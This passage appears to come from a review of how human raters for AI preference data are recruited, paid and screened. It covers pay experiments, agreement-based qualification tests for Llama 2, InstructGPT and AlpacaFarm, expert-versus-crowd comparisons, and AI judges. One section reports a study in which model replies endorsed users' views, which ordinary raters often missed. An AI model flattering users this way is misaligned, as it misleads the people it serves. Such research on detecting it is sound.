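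Even a panel matched to the census contains only people who answer surveys. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked a survey about work to records covering a whole population and found large differences in labour-market outcomes between participants and non-participants, even after adjusting for observable characteristics. A developer that has matched its raters to the census on age and education therefore can't assume they match the population on anything else.

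Contracted staff may work for longer on one project, which lets a vendor train them and give them harder tasks. But their work can be insecure. Katya, the Mercor worker described earlier, lost her project after two days. Suppose a worker is paid $45 an hour for 16 hours and then waits two working weeks for the next project. Over the 96 hours the worker was available, the $720 averages $7.50 an hour. People with savings or another job can wait, while others have to leave. Katya's account is evidence about working conditions, but it doesn't show whether the people who leave would have rated answers differently.

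### How pay changes who joins

Hourly rates vary widely. *CrossNews-UA* (2025), a project on news article similarity, set pay to match Ukraine's minimum wage, then $1.12 an hour. The vaccination researchers paid $12. For a preference dataset called Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90, depending on the rater's country and education.

People are more likely to join when the pay beats their other options, so the same rate attracts different people in different places. It may attract professionals where wages are low, and mostly students or people between jobs where wages are high. Adjusting pay to local wages reduces the differences between countries, but people within each country still have different options.

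Raising pay can make a pool either more representative or less. In the earlier example, objectors were 20 percent of the population but 7.7 percent of the pool, because they joined at a rate of 5 percent and everyone else at 15 percent. If higher pay raises the objectors' rate to 15 percent and everyone else's to 20 percent, the objectors' share of the pool rises to 15.8 percent. If it raises the rates to 6 and 27 percent, because most objectors dislike AI too much to work on it for any amount of money, their share falls to 5.3 percent.

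A developer can find out whether pay affects who joins by offering randomly chosen groups different amounts. Dutz and colleagues randomised payments this way to test for non-participation bias, and found a substantial amount. Hsieh and Kocielnik (2016), in *You Get Who You Pay for*, examined how incentives affect participation bias. Raters on higher pay may also work differently. The developer could separate the two effects by inviting people at different rates and then paying the highest rate to everyone who accepts. Any remaining difference between the groups' ratings would mostly reflect who joined.

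### How pay changes the work

The most direct comparison of volunteers with paid workers comes from astronomy. In the Planet Hunters project, volunteers look for dips in a star's brightness that might mean a planet is passing in front of it. For *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave the same task to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform. Of the 1,000 brightness graphs, 250 contained simulated dips, so the researchers knew the right answers.

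Mao and colleagues paid some workers for each graph, some for their time and some for each dip they marked. Workers could game every scheme, whether by rushing, idling or marking dips that weren't there, so the researchers required at least five seconds per graph, allowed at most eight marks, and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Quality and time spent differed significantly between the schemes, even though total pay was roughly the same. With suitable incentives, paid workers could match the volunteers' accuracy and perhaps work faster.

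Tying pay to performance seems to improve work more than raising pay does. In earlier experiments that Mao and colleagues review, higher pay per task led people to complete more tasks but not to do better work, while rewards and penalties tied to performance improved quality. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes an experiment on labelling information during disasters in which higher pay did not reliably improve the work and sometimes reduced accuracy.

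*Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes how flat payments per item reward speed and leave careful workers with very low hourly pay. At 20 cents an item, someone who takes one minute per item earns $12 an hour, while someone who takes three minutes earns $4. The slower worker is more likely to quit, so the payment rule affects who stays in the pool as well as how much effort they make. *Counting on Consensus* recommends hourly rates based on how long the work actually takes, with more money for complex items.

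These experiments on pay and performance measured the quality of participants' work but not their values. Accuracy at spotting planets is little guide to whether higher pay would change a rater's view of a crude joke. A rater who fears losing payment may guess what the client wants, as some crowdworkers report doing, but measuring the effect of that fear would require an experiment on questions without a right answer.

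### A contract for effort that the company can't see

When a company (the principal) pays a rater (the agent) for effort it can't observe, economists call it a principal-agent problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this problem for preference data. In the model, a rater considers each comparison carefully with probability η and otherwise picks an answer at random. Raising η takes effort, and each further increase takes at least as much effort as the last.

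The company offers a contract, and the rater accepts it if it is at least as good as refusing. The rater then chooses the level of care that gives the best balance of pay and effort. The pay therefore has to be enough to get the rater to join and has to make care worth the effort.

The company can only base pay on something it can measure. It could compare some ratings with an expert's, or show the rater some items twice and see whether the answers match. In both cases, the chance that a checked item passes is:

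`P(pass) = (1 + c × η) / 2`

Here c, between 0 and 1, measures how much the check reveals about the rater's care. If η is 0, the rater passes half the time by luck. For repeated items, c is close to 1 when careful raters rarely change their minds. For expert checks, c is lower when the two answers are close in quality or the expert and the rater have different tastes.

Suppose c is 0.98 for repeated items and 0.3 for expert checks. A rater who is always careful passes 99 percent of the repeated items, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time passes 89 percent. They agree with the expert 65 and 62 percent of the time, a difference too small to detect reliably with 100 checks. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 items per rater.

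They then compare two contracts. A bonus contract pays a base amount plus a fixed sum if the rater passes enough checks, while a linear contract raises pay steadily with the pass rate. Their results favour the linear contract, ideally combined with repeated items. Extra care always raises the rater's expected pay under a linear contract, but under a bonus contract it does so mainly when the rater is near the threshold. With either contract, the company does worse than it would if it could see the rater's care directly, but this shortfall shrinks as it checks more items. When the number of checks, n, is large, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n under the linear contract and to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus contract. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts it to about 25 percent of its original size under the linear contract and about 44 percent under the bonus contract.

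If the linear part of a rater's pay is $100 times the pass rate, a rater who moves from 80 percent care to full care earns an average of $9.80 more with repeated items, but only $3 more with expert checks. To create the same incentive with expert checks, the company would have to more than triple the amount at stake, and more of the rater's income would depend on luck. Liu and colleagues assume that raters dislike this risk and need compensation for it. If raters didn't mind risk, a linear contract could eliminate the shortfall.

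Other assumptions are harder to accept. The rater takes the same care over easy and hard items, does a fixed number of them, and chooses at random when careless. Real careless raters often follow a rule. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading either will pass every repeat and receive full pay. A careful rater with no settled preference will lose money and may leave, which could shift the pool's verdicts much as removing inconsistent raters did in the PluriHarms data. The model can't show this because it covers only one rater with fixed alternatives and leaves out how people with different opinions respond to the same offer. Liu and colleagues support their conclusions with proofs and simulations, and did not pay any raters under the two contracts.

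### PRISM and the choice of a winning model

Some researchers have set out to recruit a wide range of raters. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. The researchers paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 per person. Participants talked with 21 models about subjects of their choice, including controversial ones, and scored the replies.

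For the UK and US, the researchers used samples of about 300 people that Prolific matched to census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they set up 33 separate country studies so that countries with many active workers wouldn't take all the places. All participants had to speak English, and the final sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

The sample affected which models did well. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, one Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and one Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Part of this is probably noise, since even random samples of 100 participants often produced different leading models. OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena. Differences in recruitment may have contributed, but PRISM also steered participants towards values and controversial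 topics, while Arena's visitors asked more about coding and other practical tasks.

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the representative sample, and groups of 100 containing only men, only White people or only people aged 45 and over. They treated each group's highest-rated model as its choice and calculated how well that model suited the whole population and the people the group had left out.

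Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. In the US data, all-male groups made worse choices for the population than representative groups of the same size. All-White groups appeared to make better choices for the population as a whole, but worse ones for people who weren't White. This may be because White people were the majority, so sampling only them identified the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer that judges its recruitment only by average satisfaction could therefore conclude that leaving out minorities had improved the result.

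No recruitment rule would have produced a top-ranked model that most people preferred. When US participants saw the most popular model alongside three others chosen at random, they preferred it only 45 percent of the time.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), a larger study, found that preferences differed most by age. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the UK and US, also through Prolific and at £9 an hour, to compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those aged 55 and over. The researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that careful recruitment matters, but they have released the data for others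 to check.

### Community Alignment and the answers on offer

Community Alignment covers more languages than PRISM and collects more data per person. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, hired 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform. The raters made 233,319 comparisons, 66 percent of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people rated the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single question.

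The wider pool also limits each person's influence. Raters in Community Alignment made an average of 65 comparisons each, compared with about 1,470 in Anthropic's 2022 preference data, where 115 people made 169,352. Pay in Community Alignment depended on country and education, so researchers can't use the dataset to isolate the effect of pay on ratings. The pool also excludes people who wouldn't or couldn't complete the required training and pass attention tests.

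Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that recruiting a wide range of raters isn't enough if the answers they rate are too alike. In their YouGov survey, people in every country differed widely over whether they preferred secular or traditional answers, and answers stressing self-expression or survival. The 21 models they tested nearly always gave secular, self-expressive answers in English, and only 41 percent of people's preference scores fell within the models' range. When a model produced four answers to a prompt in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average. A religious rater shown four secular replies to a message about bereavement can only say which of them is best.

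The researchers addressed this with a short instruction telling one model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer to 60 percent. They then used PRISM's prompts to train models to favour each set of values. The models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals only about half the time, roughly chance level, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Those trained on the varied answers won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and also judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the comparisons when the rater's preferences are clear and consistent, and human raters would give a weaker signal.

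## Screening applicants with tests

Applicants often have to pass a qualification test before their ratings count. The test may check whether they are paying attention, understand the task, or agree with the developer. A careful applicant with unusual opinions can pass a test of attention or comprehension but may fail a test of agreement.

| Test | Example | What a failure suggests | Whom it misses |
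|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A question with an obvious answer, hidden among the others | The applicant is rushing or hasn't read the question | Attentive people who misunderstand the task |
| Comprehension | "Which of these answers breaks the written rule on medical advice?" | The applicant misread the rule, or lacks the language or knowledge to apply it | People who understand the rule but later ignore it |
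| Agreement | "Which answer is better?", marked against the staff's choice | The applicant made a mistake or has a different opinion | People who share the staff's mistakes |

### Attention and comprehension

*Good Intentions, Bad Inventions* (2022), a survey about workplace technology, asked crowdworkers how likely they were to live to age 500 and rejected anyone who didn't pick the unlikely option. The answer doesn't depend on a person's views on technology.

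Attention checks can remove a large part of the pool. *Designing Value-Centered Consent Interfaces* (2024) excluded 414 of 621 people for failing at least two, although it had recruited only crowdworkers with good records. The researchers suspected that many had used tools to fill in forms and write text automatically. But the checks themselves may also be at fault. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) found that 22 percent of workers with the platform's top qualification failed a check, and gave as one possible explanation that the checks hadn't worked as intended. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) allowed for this by using items that were obviously right or wrong and judging workers on their last 30 checks, so that nobody lost pay over one mistake.

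Attention and comprehension tests may remove some groups more than others, even though they don't select for opinion directly. The DICES quality checks, for example, removed more men than women. People reading in a second language may also fail a trick question.

Comprehension tests cover the instructions, the language or the subject. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), a study of videos that explain research papers, tested applicants with ten background questions per paper. The researchers used a language model to prepare the reference answers, so an error in those answers could cause someone who knew the subject to fail.

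Some screening tests exclude no one. All 32 people who classified research papers for *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) passed a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95 percent. When pairs of them then classified real papers, they disagreed on the main question about 10 percent of the time. A test like this may be more useful as practice than for screening applicants.

When no answer key exists, researchers sometimes use the majority's answer. *EYEORG* distinguishes control questions, which have known answers, from dropping people who deviate wildly from the majority. The majority's answer is a reasonable substitute if the question has a right answer and most people can find it. In *VISJUDGE-BENCH* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers rated charts for both accuracy and beauty, and software then flagged outlying scores for three experts to consider removing. An outlying score may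 be a mistake if the rater was judging whether an axis is misleading, but may just reflect taste if the rater was judging colour harmony.

### How three projects tested agreement

OpenAI had trouble checking raters' work as early as 2019. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, its researchers sent the data-labelling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Agreement was low because there was often no clear right answer when two outputs were similar, and this made quality hard to control.

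OpenAI screened applicants more formally for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes four criteria. The researchers compared applicants' answers with their own on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs by quality, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement on each. They also scored applicants' replies to delicate prompts out of 7, with a soft cutoff of 6. Finally, applicants rated their own ability to spot sensitive speech, a criterion OpenAI used because it couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group. The researchers then chose subjectively based on all four results and hired about 40 people.

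Meta used four tests for Llama 2, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe:

- A 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style.
- A test of 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing. Applicants had to match the team's criteria on 80 percent of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for their writing.
- A test of 31 questions, in which applicants graded some answers and ranked others. They passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26.
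- A writing test, in which they answered at least six of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

The first test checks language skills, the second checks both agreement and writing ability, and the third checks agreement. Touvron and colleagues say the process selected people for their "different data collection tasks", but Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, considers it unclear whether the process covered the people who compared answers, as opposed to those who wrote them.

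For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) needed human raters to check a system that simulates human feedback. Five student authors compared pairs of answers, chose 25 pairs on which most of them agreed, and gave these to applicants as a paid test. They hired the 16 applicants who agreed with them most. This rule is stricter when more people apply, since taking the top 16 of 200 rejects far more people than taking the top 16 of 20. A majority of five can be as narrow as three to two, so an applicant could lose a mark for agreeing with two of the authors.

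AlpacaFarm instructed raters to decide "based on your own preference" and gave taste in poems as an example. The ratings are therefore the raters' own preferences, but AlpacaFarm had already selected raters whose preferences resembled those of its five student authors.

These procedures are from 2022 and 2023, and current practice may differ. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation for six model families from five companies, up to models released in 2025. Most of the detail about choosing raters came from the early projects, while later documents focused on capabilities and test results. Possible reasons include commercial secrecy and the growing use of feedback from AI models.

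Academic papers often leave out similar details. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 rating and labelling tasks in 1,603 papers. The papers reported how people were recruited for 90 percent of tasks, but described training for only 19 percent and released guidelines for 34 percent. Without the guidelines, a reader often can't tell whether a test measured comprehension of the rules or agreement with the staff. A wrong answer shows that an applicant misunderstood the rules only if a written rule settles the question; otherwise, the applicant may just disagree with the staff.

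### What a pass mark does

The third Llama 2 test shows how strongly a pass mark can select for agreement. "More than 26" means at least 27 of the 31 questions, so an applicant can differ from the team on no more than four. If an applicant agrees with the team with probability p on each question, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

`P(pass) = sum over k = 27 to 31 of C(31, k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(31 - k)`

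Here C(31, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions match. An applicant who agrees with the team 90 percent of the time passes with probability 0.81, while one who agrees 75 percent of the time passes with probability 0.08. A difference of 15 percentage points in agreement therefore makes the first applicant almost ten times as likely to pass.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 800 agree with the team 90 percent of the time and 200 agree 75 percent of the time. About 645 of the first group pass and 17 of the second, so the second group falls from 20 percent of applicants to 2.5 percent of those who pass. Applicants also had to pass the 42-question test. If 40 of its questions measured agreement, and the answers were again independent, the second group's share would fall below 1 percent.

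These agreement rates are invented, and real answers are unlikely to be independent. Someone who disagrees with the team about one joke on religion will probably disagree about another. An applicant who disagreed with the team on all five questions about one subject and agreed on everything else would score 26 and fail.

### The case for and against agreement tests

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, an agreement test measures what the designers need. A company that has decided how its model should discuss suicide can't use raters who apply a different standard, however thoughtful they are. The test holds every applicant to the same standard, and it can reveal misunderstandings that a reading test would miss. It should also make ratings more consistent and so give the reward model a clearer pattern to learn.

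The evidence for that last benefit is weak. The InstructGPT researchers also hired raters from the same vendors without screening them. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the screened ones. This gives no sign that screening improved agreement, though it doesn't show that screening reduced it, since the groups may have rated different items. In AlpacaFarm, raters chosen for their agreement with the authors agreed with each other only 66 percent of the time.

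Screening may also matter less than its critics fear. Both groups of InstructGPT raters strongly preferred the new models to GPT-3, the older model they were built on. The researchers trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the screened raters and tested them on the choices of the rest. The reward models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time and the other raters' choices 69.6 percent of the time, so they had mostly learned preferences that the raters shared.

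But all the raters in that second experiment had passed the test, so it can't show how well the models would predict people who failed. The comparison with GPT-3 is also coarse, because the improvement was large enough for people with quite different values to notice. Only 6.9 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model were labelled as sensitive, so raters could disagree sharply about those without changing the overall result much.

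Staff don't always agree, either. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. At that rate, a researcher would have only a 5 percent chance of matching a colleague on at least 27 of 31 independent questions. A developer can avoid this problem by using only questions on which its staff agree, but staff with similar backgrounds may agree on questions that other people would answer differently.

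Disagreement can also reveal a problem with the instructions. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced raters judged whether texts were stigmatising and agreed on 62 percent of them. Two of them stayed for the next round and a new person joined. Agreement fell to 39 percent, mainly because the newcomer disagreed with the other two. An agreement test would probably have rejected the newcomer, but the researchers discussed the disagreements and revised their guidelines. The newcomer may have made more mistakes, but the researchers could only find that out by looking at the cases.

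Disagreeing with other raters also doesn't show that someone wasn't paying attention. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked how raters read pairs of answers. Those who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice, which the researchers took as a sign of indecision, disagreed with other raters more often. Rereading was more common among raters who agreed, so careful reading may help raters agree. A test that records only the final choice can't show whether an applicant disagreed because they rushed or because the decision was hard.

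Agreement tests cause a further problem when the same pool evaluates the finished model. OpenAI's researchers warned in 2019 that if the people who trained a model also judge it, a good result shows that the model learned their preferences, but not that those preferences capture what matters. Screening new raters for agreement with the staff extends this problem to them, because even if they have never seen the training data, they are likely to approve of what the staff approve of.

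### Keeping to questions with a defensible answer

Most of these objections concern questions on which a careful, informed person could reasonably disagree with the staff. A developer can leave such questions, like which of two poems is better, out of the score. One of AlpacaFarm's worked examples asks for a paraphrase of "What is the capital of France?" One response rewords the question and the other answers "Paris". The rewording is better because it follows the instruction, and an applicant can see that whatever their politics or taste.

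Suppose 23 of the 31 questions on a test have a defensible answer and the other eight are matters of value. Two equally careful applicants each get 95 percent of the 23 right. On the other eight, one agrees with the staff 90 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. If the pass mark is 27 and we again treat answers as independent, the first applicant has a 96 percent chance of passing and the second has an 8 percent chance. If the developer scores only the 23 questions and sets the pass mark at 20, about the same proportion, both applicants have a 97 percent chance of passing.

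The shorter test still filters out weak applicants. Someone with a 75 percent chance of answering each of the 23 questions correctly has a 14 percent chance of passing, and someone who guesses between two options on every question has about a 1 in 4,000 chance.

Developers can often include questions about company policy in the scored part of the test by asking which answer the written policy requires instead of which answer is better. The question then tests whether applicants can apply the policy, not whether they share the staff's opinion, so someone who thinks the policy is too cautious can still answer correctly. This works only if applicants can read the policy and it settles the case. It is also better suited to raters who are meant to apply the company's judgment than to raters who are meant to give their own, since practice in applying the policy may teach the second group to guess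 what the company wants.

The staff who decide which answers are defensible may mistake their own opinions for facts. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) concerns the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July Uprising. Applicants needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and all 14 passed. On this subject, a reference label may depend on the politics of whoever wrote it. A developer could give draft questions to people with opposing views, ask them for reasons as well as answers, and score only the questions on which they independently agree.

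The eight questions of value are still worth asking, as long as they don't count towards the result. The developer can compare the answers of those who passed with those of all applicants to see whether the scored questions are selecting for opinion.

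## Choosing between experts and ordinary raters

Some questions have a defensible answer that most people can't find. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 15 physicians checked chatbots' replies. One unsafe answer explained how to manage a child's fever but didn't mention that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. Many careful readers would approve that answer because nothing in it is wrong. Another reply, to an alcoholic who wanted to quit, left out the physical dangers of withdrawal.

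A credential is a reasonable eligibility rule here because the ratings serve as evidence of a fact that training helps people see. One way to recognise such a question is to ask whether a rater who missed the fault would change their rating once someone pointed it out. A parent who learns about the risk to young babies will almost certainly lower their rating, but hearing that a paediatrician prefers gentle replies gives a parent who prefers blunt ones no reason to change their mind.

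### What training helps raters see

Trained raters can also catch faults that ordinary raters miss in replies that contain no medical facts. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had a model reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or wanted advice. Two raters from a professional counselling programme and 94 ordinary US adults judged whether the replies endorsed the user's views, for example by agreeing with their explanation of events or their moral verdict on someone else. Of 30 endorsements that both trained raters had marked, a majority of the ordinary raters caught 18, even though the form asked about endorsement directly. The ordinary raters also found replies in the role of a friend about as helpful as replies in the role of a therapist, although the friend replies endorsed more.

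With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent. The trained raters agreed only modestly with each other on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. Chi and colleagues also point out that endorsement isn't always a fault, because agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be the right response.

Experts agree most when the evidence is in the text. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three communication experts rate 200 supportive conversations. The experts' typical agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on how much practical advice a reply gave, but 0.29 on whether it showed an understanding of the other person's feelings. Requiring a credential is therefore more useful for some questions than for others, even within one field.

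### Splitting a mixed rating

An expert's overall preference can fail to reflect the judgment the developer hired the expert to make. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians, who also scored answers for harmlessness and accuracy from -2 to +2. The model that clinicians preferred most received a failing score for harmlessness in 18 percent of ratings, compared with 6.8 percent for the model they preferred second least.

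The models didn't all face the same cases, so these figures can't show which are safer. But the clinicians' choices support the same conclusion. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their preferences than their own harmlessness and accuracy scores did, so a developer can't infer safety from an overall preference. This doesn't necessarily mean that the clinicians mistook polish for quality, because clarity and completeness matter in medicine.

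The developer can instead split the question, as Coyne advises. For the fever reply, it could:

1. Ask clinicians whether each answer contains an error or omits a necessary warning.
2. Correct those faults.
3. Ask parents which of the corrected answers they would rather receive.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) divided the work similarly in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, but without the correction step. Five physicians rated medical answers for accuracy, urgency and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated how understandable, actionable and trustworthy they were. Trustworthiness is an awkward quality for laypeople to rate, because they can report their own trust in an answer but often can't judge whether it is warranted.

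Sometimes the developer has to choose between the answers it already has. Suppose clinicians score answer A at 0.9 for safety and B at 0.6, while parents score A at 0.4 for tone and B at 0.8. If safety has weight w and tone has weight 1 - w, A wins when 0.3w is greater than 0.4(1 - w), or when w is above about 0.57, but neither group has said what w should be.

Elhassan and colleagues propose a stricter rule for ranking models. If a clinician prefers one answer but scores the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the rule reverses the preference, so any difference on either score, however small, outweighs everything else. That may be right for drug doses, but it is still a value judgment. The rule also fails when one answer is more accurate and the other less harmful, because it reverses the clinician's choice whichever answer they picked.

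### When experts disagree about values

People with the same credential can apply different values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, but their reliability on the eight qualities they rated still ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Their ratings differed from the group's average by 0.60 points on a five-point scale for replies about suicidal thoughts, and by 0.46 for replies about ADHD.

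The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether replies were clear about the limits of an AI. One gave high scores only to replies that reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional, and gave 92 percent of replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2, so averaging their scores would produce a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's judgment.

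Three psychiatrists are too few to show how the profession divides. But this dispute is about what the rule should be, and more psychiatric training wouldn't settle it. Once a developer decides whether replies must include the reminder, anyone who can read can check for it. Doctors in *Editing with AI* (2025) had a similar dispute, with some wanting answers tailored to each patient and others wanting standardised ones.

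Written criteria can break an overall judgment into smaller questions. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, pairs of experts marked whether answers met each criterion on a list, and agreed with a kappa of 0.59. Two of the three AI models that did the same marking agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. However, the people who write the list decide what a good answer contains.

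### Biased images that experts passed

Experts in a company's rules may overlook harms that the rules don't cover. In an early example, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of ratings for about 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. Five professional raters trained in safety policy had judged each image. The researchers added about 32 ratings per image from a pool of 630 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

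For a quarter of the images, most experts chose safe but the diverse pool chose unsafe. The two groups disagreed most over bias. When a prompt for a "beautiful secretary" produced a stereotyped picture, one rater objected, "A secretary does not have to be a woman". The diverse pool also rated some violent images safe that the experts had flagged.

Rastogi and colleagues chose images that experts had disagreed on, so the 25 percent figure isn't a general rate. Three-to-two splits made up 30 percent of their sample but only 8 percent of the collection it came from. The two pools also answered different questions. Experts chose between safe, unsafe and unsure, while ordinary raters scored harm to themselves and harm to other people from 0 to 4, and the researchers used the higher score. In the text conversations of the earlier DICES dataset, experts were the stricter group, so a developer can't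 assume that either pool is the more cautious one.

### Experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) provides the clearest test of how much the choice matters for preference data. It uses MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Each comparison has ratings from two crowdworkers and two screened experts.

The two experts on an item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, which leaves about half the items without an expert majority. The main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 items on which raters agreed within each pool, crowdworkers and experts. The pools gave different labels to 23.6 percent of these items. On 9.2 percent, they named opposite winners, and in the other disagreements one pool chose a winner and the other a tie.

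Including the other items requires a rule for split votes, and the results depend heavily on that rule:

| Treatment of split votes | Labels differ | Winner reverses | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave those items out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Take A over B, and B over a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Take B over a tie, and a tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
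| Take A over a tie, and a tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

Jha treats 9.2 percent as a minimum, because items on which the raters within each pair agree are probably easier. A second dataset, MT-Bench, gave similar results, although it compares the benchmark's authors with recruited experts. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5 percent and chose opposite winners on 8.5 percent.

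These figures don't show that expertise caused the differences. Suppose that on every item, 82 percent of raters in both pools would choose A. Two raters would then both choose A 67.2 percent of the time and both choose B 3.2 percent of the time. When the two experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary raters did too, the pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9 percent of the time. Comparing two pairs of experts on the same items would show how much of the 9.2 percent is such chance variation, but MultiPref has only two experts per item.

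### Why six models kept their order

Expert labels and crowd labels ranked the six models in the same order. Reversals in opposite directions largely cancelled out, so switching rater pools changed no model's win rate by more than 2.8 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The closest two models kept their order, but Jha estimates that they had about a 38 percent chance of swapping places.

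Models on a longer list are closer together if the list covers the same range. Two neighbours swap if the change in pool moves one relative to the other by more than the gap between them. These relative movements have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and ten models spread evenly over the same range would be 2.2 points apart. If the movements follow a normal distribution, each of the nine neighbouring pairs has about a 20 percent chance of swapping, and the chance that at least one pair swaps is about 86 percent. For 20 models, that chance is above 99 percent.

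The figure of 0.86 is less reliable than it looks. Jha supports the method by noting that it gives a 28 percent chance of a swap for six evenly spaced models, the same as redrawing the real items at random and ranking the models again. But the real models weren't evenly spaced, and the method gives about 60 percent for their actual gaps, so the match seems to be partly a coincidence. The general point still holds, because crowding more models into the same range makes swaps more likely.

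A stable ranking is also weak evidence about training, because each reversed label affects training even if the reversals cancel out in the ranking. Jha expects training to suffer for this reason but didn't train any models. The pools' labels differed about half the time, whether the two models were similar in quality or far apart.

### Which raters AI judges resemble

Developers often use one model to judge another, and justify this by reporting how often the judge agrees with people. Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, two from Qwen and one from Google. All three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. When the two groups disagreed, the judge with the largest gap matched the crowdworkers in 46 percent of cases, the experts in 34 percent and neither in the rest.

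These results cover only items on which a judge gave the same verdict whichever answer came first. Across all items, the lean shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it might be zero. Swapping the order of the answers reversed 24 to 45 percent of the judges' decisions.

The cause of the AI judges' lean toward crowdworkers is unknown. Jha first suspected that random errors were obscuring the judges' agreement with people, but withdrew this explanation because it predicted that the most consistent judge would lean most, and that judge leaned least. The judges may instead have learned crowdworkers' preferences during training, but testing that would require knowing who rated their training data.

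An AI judge can agree with experts much more than with crowdworkers. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. One crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. Their scores depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarised it. The experts had seen one another's scores before a second round of rating, so expertise wasn't the only difference between the groups.

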